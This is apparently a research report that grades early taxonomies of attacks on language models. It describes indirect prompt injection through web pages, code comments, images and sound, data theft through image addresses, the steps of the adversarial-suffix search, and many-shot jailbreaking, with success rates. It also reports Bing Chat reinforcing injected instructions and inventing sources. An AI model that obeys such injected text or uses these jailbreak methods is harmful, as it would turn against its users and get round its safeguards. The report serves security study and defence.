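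Remote control worked by making the assistant fetch new commands from the attacker's server. After a single injection, the attacker could keep changing the commands, much as criminals control networks of infected computers. But text-davinci-003 often strayed from its task, and the attack was hard to sustain over several exchanges. Greshake and colleagues expected better models to overcome these problems. They argued that larger models and longer inputs would make injected instructions more effective, because the models would be better at following any instructions. Perez and Ribeiro had seen a hint of this when they found that the most capable version of GPT-3 was the easiest to hijack.

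One objection was that the model would overlook planted text among everything else it was reading. The researchers tested this with their mock search application by hiding a short instruction in a comment in the source of a Wikipedia article about Einstein, where a reader of the page would not see it. The instruction made the assistant search for a particular keyword, which brought up a second, much longer set of instructions. The first instruction worked even when it made up only 1.8% of the text in front of the model. The second set could be as long and conspicuous as the attacker liked, since the user never saw it.

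Two of the February tests involved real products. In one, Greshake and colleagues pasted an article with an instruction in the middle into ChatGPT, to imitate the model retrieving the article itself, and ChatGPT followed the instruction. The other test was on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot collects snippets from files the programmer has recently opened, so they planted text in a comment in one file, and this changed Copilot's suggestion in another. No automated test of the software would catch the planted text, because comments don't run. The attack worked much less well inside larger programs, and they thought more research was needed to find out whether it was practical.

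### May: attacks on Bing Chat

For the May version, Greshake and colleagues rebuilt the mock applications on GPT-4 and tested many of the attacks on Bing Chat, which also ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open when it ran in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. The researchers put the attacks in web pages stored on their own computers to avoid exposing other users.

Some results went beyond what Greshake and colleagues had asked for. In one test, they told Bing Chat not to draw answers from *The New York Times*. Bing Chat then searched on its own for material against the newspaper. In one session, it cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge as evidence that the paper had lost credibility, though the article was unrelated to its credibility. Greshake and colleagues concluded that a model may use its tools to reinforce an injected instruction,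 and that this could be more dangerous in more autonomous future systems.

The availability attacks were new tests of a different kind. One planted instruction made Bing Chat carry out a loop of time-consuming tasks in the background before answering, and it often timed out. Another told it to begin each sentence with a special marker that it could not reproduce, which left users with a list of links and no text. A third had it replace each letter in its search terms with a lookalike that a computer treats as a different character. The search then returned useless results, and Bing Chat sometimes invented an answer and cited those results as its source.

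The timeouts are an example of forced overcomputation. But Bing Chat was a released product, so under the reference-event rule the test gets no grade. The same applies to anything else in the May version that first worked on Bing Chat.

The paper gives no success rates for these attacks, because Bing Chat kept changing and a conversation can go many ways. As weaker evidence of how easy the attacks were, it reports that the prompts often worked at the first attempt, and Greshake and colleagues left their spelling mistakes in to show this. This is enough to establish that the attacks were possible, which is all that the grades require, but not how often they would have succeeded against ordinary users.

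### What they named without showing

Other predictions went further than the tests. Several of them changed between the two versions.

| Attack | February 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in images | Called feasible but unexplored | Some success in steering LLaVA, a small open model |
| Disguised text | Stronger models expected to read text too garbled for people to notice | Base64 worked on Bing Chat; encryption named as a possibility |
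| Spread between models | Shown with one mock email assistant | Named for teams of agents working together |
| Lasting infection | Shown with a mock assistant's notes | Named for agents that plan and reflect on their own output |

In February they mentioned images in a single sentence, as something an attacker might use once models could read them, which counts as "named" on the five-step scale. By May they had tested the idea on smaller models that imitated the image-reading version of GPT-4, because they had no access to GPT-4's version. They said that finding reliable methods and hiding the text from human eyes would need further work. They also wrote that similar attacks "should be expected" with any other kind of input that developers added. This prediction covers sound, and it is useful because it gives developers something specific to test whenever a product gains a new kind of input.

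Greshake and colleagues showed that Bing Chat would decode a Base64 instruction and obey it without further guidance on what to do with the decoded text. They reasoned that a model able to run Python code could decrypt text in almost any cipher an attacker chose, but they did not test this.

The remarks about agents are the most far-sighted part of the May version, but also the least specific. Greshake and colleagues suggested that injections might spread from one agent to another, persist because an agent kept rereading its own plans, or deceive an agent supervising the others. They called these directions worth investigating. A developer building a team of agents would have known to look at the messages between them, but not which attack to expect first.

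The classification does not cover some later attacks because it deals with how a third party's text gets into an application. It includes little about users who overcome a model's refusals over a long conversation, or about why the number of examples in a prompt would matter.

### The August talk

In August 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues presented the research again in *Compromising LLMs*, a talk at the large security conference Black Hat, and looked back at their own forecasts. They wrote in their slides that the attacks were speculative when the first version came out, and on the final slide they summed up their February speculation with "We were right." They also reported that they had informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's federal office for information security once all the attacks had worked "as predicted" on systems such as Bing.

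That is fair for planted text on web pages, but too generous for attacks through memory and email, which the team had shown only on mock applications. Six months after the first demonstrations, the slides still list infected memory, worms and networks of remotely controlled assistants under the heading "Future Attacks". This suggests that the people watching most closely did not yet know of such attacks on real products.

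Attacks using images had developed faster. Under the same heading, Greshake and colleagues already cited Rehberger, who had got Google's Bard to follow instructions in a picture, and other researchers who had computed an image perturbation that worked as a jailbreak for many different requests. The idea had taken up one sentence in February and was a documented attack by August, so later classifications had very little time to predict it.

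The talk also covered a way to steal data that doesn't require the user to click on anything, unlike the earlier version with the name in a link. Many assistants can display an image from the web by requesting it from a given address. An attacker can make the assistant write an image address containing the user's data. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

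The slides say that there is no mitigation and "there can be no mitigation", but nothing in the talk proves this. The May paper had only called a foolproof solution hard to imagine. The same slides suggest sandboxing, which limits what the software around a model can do and can reduce the damage even if the model can still be tricked.

### OWASP's ten entries

OWASP is best known for its ranking of the most serious weaknesses in websites, which many companies use as a checklist. In August 2023, it released a similar list for applications built on language models, followed by a light revision in October. Contributors proposed 43 threats and reduced them to ten through several rounds of voting. The order therefore reflects what practitioners were worried about rather than a count of incidents. Voting probably also favors threats that most voters have already heard of.

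The ten entries were:

1. Prompt injection, both direct and indirect.
2. Insecure output handling, where an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it.
3. Training data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns.
4. Model denial of service.
5. Supply chain vulnerabilities, which come in with datasets, models or plugins from other parties.
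6. Sensitive information disclosure.
7. Insecure plugin design.
8. Excessive agency.
9. Overreliance, where people trust a model's output without checking it.
10. Model theft.

Excessive agency was the most original of these. OWASP (2023) defined it as a system taking actions with unintended consequences because it had too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. An assistant that only needs to summarize a user's email has too much functionality if it can also send email, too many permissions if it can open colleagues' mailboxes, and too much autonomy if it deletes messages without asking.

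These are design choices, not attacks, and they determine how much damage an attack or a mistake by the model can do. Unlike a list of tricks, the entry helped developers limit the damage from attacks they could not foresee, for example by removing the ability to send email. But it is hard to grade as a forecast, because it fits nearly every later attack on an agent without describing any of them. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the entry ranks third in the 2026 edition.

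The entry on plugins, which are add-ons that let a model use outside services, was more specific. OWASP warned that plugins could have insecure inputs and insufficient access control, with consequences "like remote code execution", in which an attacker runs programs on somebody else's machine. In an early draft, OWASP had ranked insecure plugins tenth and traced the problem to plugins that accept free-form text.

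OWASP's mention of code execution is enough for a rating of "named" on attacks through tools. But OWASP's contributors may have been recording something they had seen rather than forecasting it, since the Black Hat slides from the same month already cite Rehberger's attack on a ChatGPT plugin that managed code repositories.

The plugin entry also doesn't cover poisoned tool descriptions, although its wording is similar. OWASP was concerned with text that passes from the model into a plugin, which might run it without checking. In a poisoned description, the harmful text passes from the plugin into the model. The supply chain entry comes closer, because OWASP listed third-party plugins among the components that add vulnerabilities. A careful reader would have checked where a plugin came from and what its code did, but had no particular reason to suspect the text describing the plugin to the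 model. "Label only" seems the right grade for this passage.

OWASP described model denial of service as an attack that makes a model use an exceptionally large amount of resources, which slows the service for everyone and can run up high costs. Its examples included queuing many demanding tasks, sending unusual queries that strain the system, and flooding the model with input. This clearly describes forced overcomputation. The paper on the HackAPrompt contest, which came out around the same time, included "token wasting," which has the same purpose. The idea was no longer new by August, because Greshake and colleagues had made Bing Chat time out in May.

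The list has no heading for attacks on an assistant's stored memory. Memory poisoning changes what the model reads later but not the model itself, unlike training data poisoning, which changes the model before its release. The two also need different defenses, since checking the training data would not have protected the notes in Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant.

### The NIST draft and what came after it

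In March 2023, about two weeks after the first version of Greshake and colleagues' paper, NIST published a draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), to replace a draft from 2019. Oprea and Vassilev wanted to give research on attacks against all kinds of machine learning a common vocabulary. Most of that research was about systems that classify images, files or network traffic. They grouped attacks by whether the attacker aims to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, and then by what the attacker must control, such as the training data or the inputs. The main classes were evasion, where a small change to an input makes a model misjudge it; poisoning, where the attacker tampers with training; and privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model.

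Oprea and Vassilev discussed language models in the draft mostly as a privacy risk. They noted that the training data inevitably includes addresses, phone numbers and other personal information, that researchers had extracted memorized text from GPT-2, and that larger models tend to memorize more.

Oprea and Vassilev give prompt injection two sentences in the discussion and an entry in the glossary. In one sentence, they call it an effective way "to trigger bad behaviour in the bot" and cite a news item from September 2022. In the other, they suggest that training a chatbot on attacks written by people, or on human feedback about its answers, may make it more resistant. The glossary defines prompt injection as malicious instructions that make a system write about a topic its designers prohibited, which is closer to a jailbreak. By that definition, the self-forwarding email would not have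 been a prompt injection, because nobody had prohibited the assistant from sending invitations.

In the next paragraph of the draft, Oprea and Vassilev worried that an attack might change the subject of a conversation without the user suspecting it, so that a chatbot gave misleading or harmful advice. The user is the victim here, as in indirect injection, but Oprea and Vassilev did not explain how the attacker would get in. They added that the possible harms went beyond those in their own classification, an admission that it did not yet fit chatbots. They also excluded attacks on the platforms around a model, which left little room for tools or stored memory.

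The older research did help with another kind of attack. The draft's diagram includes energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker with no inside knowledge sends inputs that make a model use far more time and electricity than usual. Researchers had already built such attacks for several kinds of neural network, so forced overcomputation was listed in the draft in March, before Bing Chat's timeouts and OWASP's list.

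Oprea and Vassilev explained the two main techniques behind computed strings. An attacker with full access to a model can use its gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, to search for an input that produces the wrong result. An attacker without access can run the search on a substitute model and try the result on the real target, because such inputs often work on more than one model. They thought text was harder to attack than images, because words cannot change by tiny amounts and the altered text had to keep its meaning. Keeping the meaning matters if the aim is to slip a spam message past a filter. But a user who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden question doesn't need the added string to mean anything, so a reader who took the requirement literally would have looked for the wrong kind of string.

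Their treatment of images and sound has a similar gap. They warned that combining several kinds of input did not make a model robust, and that disturbing only one of them could be enough to compromise the model. They also described an attack on speech recognition that made a recording sound almost unchanged to a person while the software transcribed it as any text the attacker chose. A recording could therefore carry hidden commands to an assistant that acts on transcribed speech. They did not draw that conclusion, so the passage counts as "implied" for this kind of attack.

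The final version of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) came out in January 2024, although its designation, NIST AI 100-2e2023, has the earlier year. It kept the old scheme for predictive AI (the report's term) and added a second one for generative AI. The second scheme has a fourth objective, abuse, for attackers who use a system for their own purposes, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. It also has a new attacker capability, resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it is running. Direct and indirect prompt injection each have a section, and the section on indirect injection covers all four objectives.

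Vassilev and colleagues also came much closer to the cause, tracing many of the weaknesses to the fact that a model receives data and instructions through the same channel, which they compared to SQL injection. They noted that in some agent systems, the model chooses among tools based on a configuration written in ordinary language. Later attacks placed poisoned tool descriptions in that configuration, but in that passage they did not consider who might be able to write it.

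This report grades only the March 2023 draft, because the final version came out ten months later, after Greshake and colleagues had attacked Bing Chat, Rehberger had attacked plugins and Bard, and OWASP had published its list. The final version is a good summary of 2023, but grading it as a forecast would give NIST too much credit. Comparing the two versions does show how quickly the field moved. The March draft, written by two experts in attacks on machine learning, covered prompt injection in two sentences and a glossary entry. The January 2024 version gave it its own branch of the taxonomy.

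### Why MITRE ATLAS gets no grade

MITRE's ATLAS was the other official reference that a security team might have consulted in 2023. It lists the techniques that attackers can use against AI systems at each stage of an attack, from gathering information about the target to causing the final damage. The techniques come from real incidents and researchers' demonstrations, which ATLAS presents as case studies.

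ATLAS is therefore a catalog of documented attacks by design. A company can still use it to prepare for a technique before criminals take it up, which may happen long after researchers have demonstrated it. But ATLAS cannot list a technique before researchers demonstrate it, and the reference events that decide the grades are usually the researchers' work. Scoring ATLAS for foresight would penalize it for something its makers never attempted.

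## 2023 to 2026: attacks through images, sound and computed strings

Attacks through images, sound and computed strings all grew out of research on adversarial examples, which was about ten years old in 2023. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Anyone writing a classification in 2023 could have drawn on this research, but it was hard to see how it would apply to chatbots.

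### What researchers already knew

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews the older work. By 2014, researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could change an image classifier's answer, and that a picture computed to fool one model often fooled others. By 2019, they had found disturbances for images, sound and text that were universal, meaning that they work on many different inputs.

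Some of this work was on language models. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used a small version of GPT-2 to compute strings that also worked on a larger version. In 2023, Jones and colleagues computed three-token prompts that made GPT-2 write toxic text, and roughly half of these prompts also worked on OpenAI's davinci-002.

Text was still much harder to attack than images, partly because, as the NIST draft noted, words cannot change by tiny amounts. There are also far more possible images than possible texts of comparable size. According to *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), an image 224 pixels square can take about 10^362,507 different values. The text that would take up the same room in one model's input, 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, can take about 10^128.

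A reader of this literature in early 2023 could have expected that a chatbot that accepted pictures would be easier to attack through the pictures than through the text, and that attackers would compute an input on an open model and try it on a closed one. Of the seven classifications, the NIST draft by Oprea and Vassilev came closest to anticipating these attacks, because attacks of this kind were their field.

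### Readable words in a picture

The simplest image attack is to write the instruction into the picture. Greshake and colleagues did this with some success on the open model LLaVA in the May 2023 version of their paper. Two months later, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues reported in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023) that adding readable text to an image did not work for them on LLaVA or PandaGPT, another open model, but noted that it might work on models trained to read text in images. In mid-2023 the attack therefore worked unreliably, but it was likely to improve as models learned to read.

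In *FigStep* (November 2023), Gong, Ran and colleagues turned a forbidden question into the heading of an empty numbered list and made the list into an image. They gave the model this image with a harmless typed request to fill in the items. The attack needed no access to the model's internals.

The attack was tested on six open models with 500 harmful questions on ten topics. Each question was tried five times and counted as a success if any attempt produced a forbidden answer. The average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed as plain text.

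The high rate for plain text shows that some of these models rarely refused even without the image. On one of them, the image raised the rate only from 83.4% to 85.2%. The model built on Llama 2 is a better test because Meta had trained Llama 2 carefully to refuse. On the seven topics where this model usually refused plain text, the image raised the rate from 5% to 77%.

OpenAI had anticipated the problem for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and scanned pictures for harmful text. The basic attack succeeded on 34% of a smaller set of 50 questions, compared with 18% for typed questions. The success rate rose to 70% when Gong and colleagues cut the harmful phrase into pieces, put each piece in its own image, and asked the model to join them. This is payload splitting, which Kang and colleagues had described for text in early 2023. In a later revision, Gong and colleagues also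 tested GPT-4o and found success rates of 28% for typed questions, 48% for the basic attack and 62% for the split version.

A scanner also has to judge whether the text it finds is harmful. An ordinary text-recognition program correctly read about 89% of Gong and colleagues' images. But Llama 2 classified only 40% of the extracted texts as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. The texts were written as list headings, which are less obviously requests for help than questions are.

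### Images and sounds that nobody can read

In June 2023, Qi and colleagues published an attack that puts no words in the picture at all. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and searched for the image that made the model most likely to write them. In symbols, they looked for the image x that minimizes

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x) + … + log p(y₆₆ | x)]

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes sentence y after seeing x. The gradient of this sum shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would lower the total. The program nudges all the pixels in the helpful direction, measures again, and repeats this 5,000 times. In some runs, Qi and colleagues started from a photograph of a panda and limited how far any pixel could move. In others, they started from random noise and set no limit.

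"Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models" (2023) describes an image computed to make a model more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. The researchers expected the image to make models write insults, but it also made them comply with unrelated requests, such as one for instructions for a murder. On the open model MiniGPT-4, compliance with requests about violence and crime rose from 50% with an ordinary picture to 84% with a version of the image that had no limit on pixel changes. Compliance with requests for disinformation rose from 49% to 91%.

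MiniGPT-4 was again a weak test, since it complied about half the time without an attack. Qi and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, using 1,225 text prompts known to provoke toxic writing. Images computed on this model raised the share of toxic outputs from 9% to 52%. Images computed on other models raised it only to 18% or 21%, so the attack was much weaker without access to the target.

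In their revised paper of August 2023, they also ran the search on text for comparison. This took about twelve times as much computation and worked less well. On requests about violence and crime, the computed text lowered the success rate to 24%. They cautioned that better search methods might narrow the gap.

Qi and colleagues had success with a defense that added random noise to the attacking image and then used an image generator to restore it, which removed most of the computed pattern. On MiniGPT-4, toxic outputs fell from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the rate for a harmless picture. However, the test did not include attacking images computed to survive this treatment.

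In that attack, the user is the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same mathematics a month later to attack an innocent user, who receives a picture by email or finds a sound clip on a website and asks a chatbot about it. Even a chatbot with no access to the web or to email is therefore open to indirect injection, because the user gives it the picture or clip that contains the attack.

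The researchers' program searched for a change to the image or recording that made the model begin its reply by saying it would follow the attacker's instruction. The chatbot kept that reply in the conversation and processed it again before each later answer, so it continued to follow the instruction. In the demonstrations, a picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate, one recording made PandaGPT mention Italy in its answers, and another made it output a phishing message. The models could still describe the picture or sound correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect the file.

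Bagdasaryan and colleagues called these results proofs of concept and gave no success rates. The attacks needed full access to the model, and the model repeated the instruction in its first reply, where the user could see it. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes how to compute an image that steers the model's answers without making it repeat the instruction. MiniGPT-4 refused a typed instruction to talk like a certain character but followed an image computed to have the same effect.

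### How a program finds a suffix

Text attacks soon caught up with image attacks. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported that existing search programs were too weak to attack safety-trained text models reliably, while images broke similar models easily. The paper warned against treating the failed text attacks as evidence of safety, because brute force found working inputs where the programs failed. It conjectured that better text attacks would give the same control as images, which Zou and colleagues confirmed in July. This conjecture is one of the clearest successful forecasts in the field, although it isn't in any of the seven classifications.

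Zou and colleagues add a string of tokens, the suffix, to the end of a forbidden request. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a target, which is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. The score to minimize is −log p(target | request + suffix).
2. Start from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens.
3. For each of the 20 positions, use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the score most, and keep the best 256.
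4. Pick 512 of these single replacements at random, run the model on each, and keep the one with the lowest score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 500 rounds.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient is only a rough guide. It estimates the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. An earlier method, AutoPrompt (2020), was almost the same but tried replacements at only one position, chosen in advance. Considering every position made a large difference. On Llama 2, a single suffix from the new method worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt.

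To get a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the scores for 25 requests, starting with one and adding the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. It also adds up scores across models to get a suffix that works on several of them.

Zou and colleagues took the idea of targeting a willing opening from earlier jailbreak research, including work by Wei and colleagues, who had shown that a model rarely refuses once it has begun its reply that way. Wei and colleagues asked the model for such an opening, a request that a company can train it to decline. Zou and colleagues instead computed a string that makes the opening likely, even if the string is meaningless.

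### Why suffixes worked on other models

Zou and colleagues computed their suffixes on small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on commercial models whose internals they could not see. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that succeeded. The last column counts a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked, one of which combined the other three.

| Model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
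|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

(The figures for PaLM 2 are somewhat generous, because the researchers checked eight answers to each request instead of one.)

One likely reason for the transfer is that Vicuna's makers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers on image attacks had long known that attacks transfer easily between a model and its copies. This could explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5, but not why nearly half the requests succeeded on Claude 1, another company's model. A more general theory from the older research is that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, so an input that exploits one of them works on many models. Zou and colleagues thought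 some transfer might be unavoidable among models trained on similar text.

They also asked why similar methods had not achieved this earlier, and answered that researchers on text attacks had mostly tried to fool classifiers, such as programs that judge whether a review is positive. Turning a review into gibberish doesn't show that the classifier was fooled, because the review no longer has a right answer. The NIST draft took its requirement to preserve meaning from that research, but a suffix for a chatbot doesn't need to meet it.

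### How these attacks fare now

Even in 2023, the suffixes worked less well on newer models, as the figures for Claude 2 show. Zou and colleagues were reluctant to call this progress because Claude 2 may only have been less similar to Vicuna. They also got Claude 2 to comply with one request by first playing a word game that replaced the key terms.

Later tests on open models gave mixed results. Gong and colleagues ran the search against MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, using only questions the model refused when asked in plain text. After about 128,000 queries, the search succeeded on 0% to 10% of questions, depending on the topic, while their own image attack succeeded on 38% to 86%. Zou and colleagues had reported much higher rates for the search on Llama 2 itself, so the result depends heavily on the questions and the search setup.

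Gibberish is also easy to detect. A filter can measure a text's perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model, and reject the text if its perplexity is too high. *Walking the Embedding Space* (October 2026) lists such filters among the defenses that companies use. They make a crude suffix less useful against a commercial chatbot, but they do little for an open model that an attacker runs on their own computer, where the attacker can also run the search on the target itself.

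The same filters don't protect against images. *Walking the Embedding Space* describes an attack that uses an image to deliver an instruction to systems that look up pictures and documents in a private store before answering. The paper notes that the usual defenses check the text but not the pixels. It doesn't present the use of images as new, because this was a standard technique by 2026.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) examined 932 papers on attacks from 2023 to the first half of 2026 and found the suffix search in 376 of them, under 29 different names. Of the 507 types of attack in their catalogue, 61 get around safety measures that cover only text, mostly through images. These counts measure how much attention researchers gave to attacks, not how often the attacks work. Success rates from 2023 and 2024 don't indicate how often a given image or suffix would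 work on a 2026 model.

Attention is also uneven, as Iyer and colleagues found that 53 of the 61 types aim at harmful answers and only eight at taking over a system or its tools. The smaller group matters more for agents that operate a computer from screenshots, because these agents receive any text on a web page as part of an image. None of the three main test suites they examined covers this combination of takeover attacks and screenshots. Iyer and colleagues also had to add audio steganography, which hides a message inside a recording, to their catalogue because no paper in the collection mentioned it.

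### Does mismatched generalization imply image attacks?

Wei and colleagues use "mismatched generalization" to mean that models have abilities their safety training does not cover. All their examples are text, and they never mention images. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* later applied the idea to image attacks, but those attacks were already known to work, so the survey does not show that a reader could have derived them beforehand.

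A developer who knew the theory and how these open models were built and tested should have expected attacks that put readable words in a picture to work. The models' developers connected an image reader to a language model that already had safety training on text, and most did not test the combined system carefully for safety. That system could read a request in a picture but had never learned to refuse one there.

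This can be checked because Gong and colleagues varied one part of the attack at a time on 50 questions.

| How the request reached the model | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Question in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Empty list typed, with the request to fill it in | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Empty list in an image, with the request typed | 92% | 90% | 82% |

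The last two rows contain the same words, and moving some of them into a picture made the attack far more successful. CogVLM's 0% means little because it handled typed requests without an image badly. Gong and colleagues also compared how the models represented harmless and forbidden questions internally. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two sets of representations were clearly separate when the questions were typed but overlapped when they were presented as images. Both results are what one would expect from mismatched generalization.

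The first two rows fit the theory less well. Putting a plain question into a picture should have worked too, but on two of the three models it did worse than typing the question. The attack also needed the half-finished list, which prompts the model to continue a text and is closer to Wei and colleagues' other cause, competing objectives. Mismatched generalization therefore implies that models are vulnerable to pictures of text, but not which of these attacks will succeed.

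The idea that attacks exploit gaps in safety training does not imply that the computed images would work. Similar images fool classifiers that have no safety training, so such a gap cannot be the basic reason the images work. They also don't rely on an ability, such as reading, that the model picked up in pretraining. And when the planted instruction is to talk like a pirate, it contains nothing that safety training teaches a model to refuse.

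A computed image can still be counted as mismatched generalization, because it is unlike anything in the safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* states the idea about that broadly, saying that safety mechanisms "fail against unknown attack patterns". But an idea this broad fits every successful attack, so it does not predict computed images in particular.

### Reference events and grades

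The reference event for images and sound is the May 2023 version of Greshake and colleagues' paper, which qualifies because LLaVA was a released model. The paper's February version came before the event, so it can be graded. Liu and colleagues published in the same month as the event, and Wei and colleagues, OWASP, and Schulhoff and colleagues published later, so those four get no grade.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues could not get readable text to work on LLaVA, so a stricter reader might choose Qi and colleagues' June 2023 paper as the event. That would add an "absent" rating for Liu and colleagues, who had no pattern involving images, and leave Greshake and colleagues with a rating of at least "named". For sound alone, the event would be Bagdasaryan and colleagues' July paper.

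The reference event for computed strings is Zou and colleagues' paper of July 2023. The strings that earlier researchers computed for GPT-2 don't count here, because GPT-2 had no safety training and so no refusals to overcome. Counting them would move the event to 2019, making all seven classifications too late to have anticipated it. Counting the brute-force results of June 2023 would make only Wei and colleagues' classification too late. As it is, that classification came out a few weeks before Zou and colleagues' paper, which cites it.

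Their grade on computed strings is the hardest to decide. They set aside the research on adversarial examples because it was about making models err, while jailbreaks tend to be readable. But they asked whether access to a model's internals would allow stronger jailbreaks and whether programs could discover jailbreaks automatically. "Implied" fits better than "named" because they asked whether such attacks were possible but didn't describe one, though a generous grader could choose "named".

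| Classification | Images and sound | Computed strings |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022 | Label only: "goal hijacking" fits any input that changes the model's task, and a 2023 survey did file image attacks there | Label only: "goal hijacking" also fits a computed string that makes a model print a chosen phrase |
| Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Named: they wrote that attackers might use images once models could read them | Absent: they mentioned optimization only to say that prompt injection is simpler |
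| NIST draft, March 2023 | Implied: it described recordings with hidden words that fool transcription software, but not assistants that obey them | Implied: it explained gradient search and transfer, but expected the altered text to keep its meaning |
| Liu and colleagues, May 2023 | No grade: published in the month of the reference event | Absent: all ten patterns are ways of wording a prompt by hand |
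| Wei and colleagues, July 2023 | No grade: too late | Implied: they explained why a willing opening defeats refusal, which is what the search aims for |
| OWASP, August 2023 | No grade: too late | No grade: too late |
| HackAPrompt, late 2023 | No grade: too late | No grade: too late |

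## 2024 to 2026: attacks through many examples and long conversations

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic published a jailbreak that fills one prompt with hundreds of invented examples, and researchers at Microsoft published one that gradually leads to a forbidden answer through an ordinary-looking conversation. Both consist of readable text, unlike a computed string, and work without access to a model's internals. They depend mostly on the length of the prompt or conversation.

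### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the typical window in early 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take in a million tokens or more, enough for several long novels.

A longer context window has room for more examples, and models learn from examples. A model that sees a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word into French without retraining. This is called in-context learning, and each example is a "shot".

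In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used in-context learning to teach models to comply with harmful requests. They had a model without safety training write hundreds of harmful questions and helpful answers. They shuffled these pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the question they wanted answered, and sent everything as a single message. The target model had never given any of those answers, but it tended to continue the pattern. The basic version worked only through an API, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert a false conversation history.

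### What the number of examples does

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0. The table shows how often it gave harmful answers to four categories of request, according to the detailed results Anil and colleagues published later that year. Another copy of Claude 2.0 classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
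|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The longest prompts were about 70,000 tokens, and the attack's success rates were still rising at that length. Other models were vulnerable too. With around 128 examples, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly always answered yes-or-no personality questions the way a psychopath would.

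Part of the team repeated the work with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack tested. Adding phrasing from other jailbreaks raised the success rate to around 40%.

The examples could cover different topics from the final question. Claude 2.0 answered questions about deception after seeing examples from every category except deception, though examples about discrimination alone did not work. Using other topics helps attackers who want dangerous information, because they usually have none to put in the examples.

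### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that a simple formula links the number of examples, n, to the success of the attack:

L(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

L(n) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples. A lower L means a more successful attack. C reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, α is how fast that resistance falls with more examples, and K is the floor below which L cannot fall, however many examples are added.

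To illustrate with made-up constants, suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. Suppose also that the harmful answer is a single word and that all requests are equally hard.

| Examples (n) | L(n) | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each fourfold increase in examples halves L. Nothing special happens at any point on the curve, yet the attack goes from hopeless to likely.

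The formula also shows which defenses would keep working as context windows grow. With K at 0, the number of examples needed to bring L down to 1 is C^(1/α), which is 64 here. Safety training that doubles C to 16 raises that number to 256, which an attacker can supply once the window is long enough. Halving α to 0.25 instead raises it to 4,096. Raising K to 3 would cap the probability at 5% however long the prompt.

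In-context learning on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also follows a power law. Anil and colleagues derived a power law from a simplified model too, in which the network averages information from each example and the average stabilizes as examples accumulate. Both results suggest that the jailbreak uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, so a defense that disables that mechanism could make the model less useful. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from the examples and were easier to attack this way.

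### Defenses against many examples

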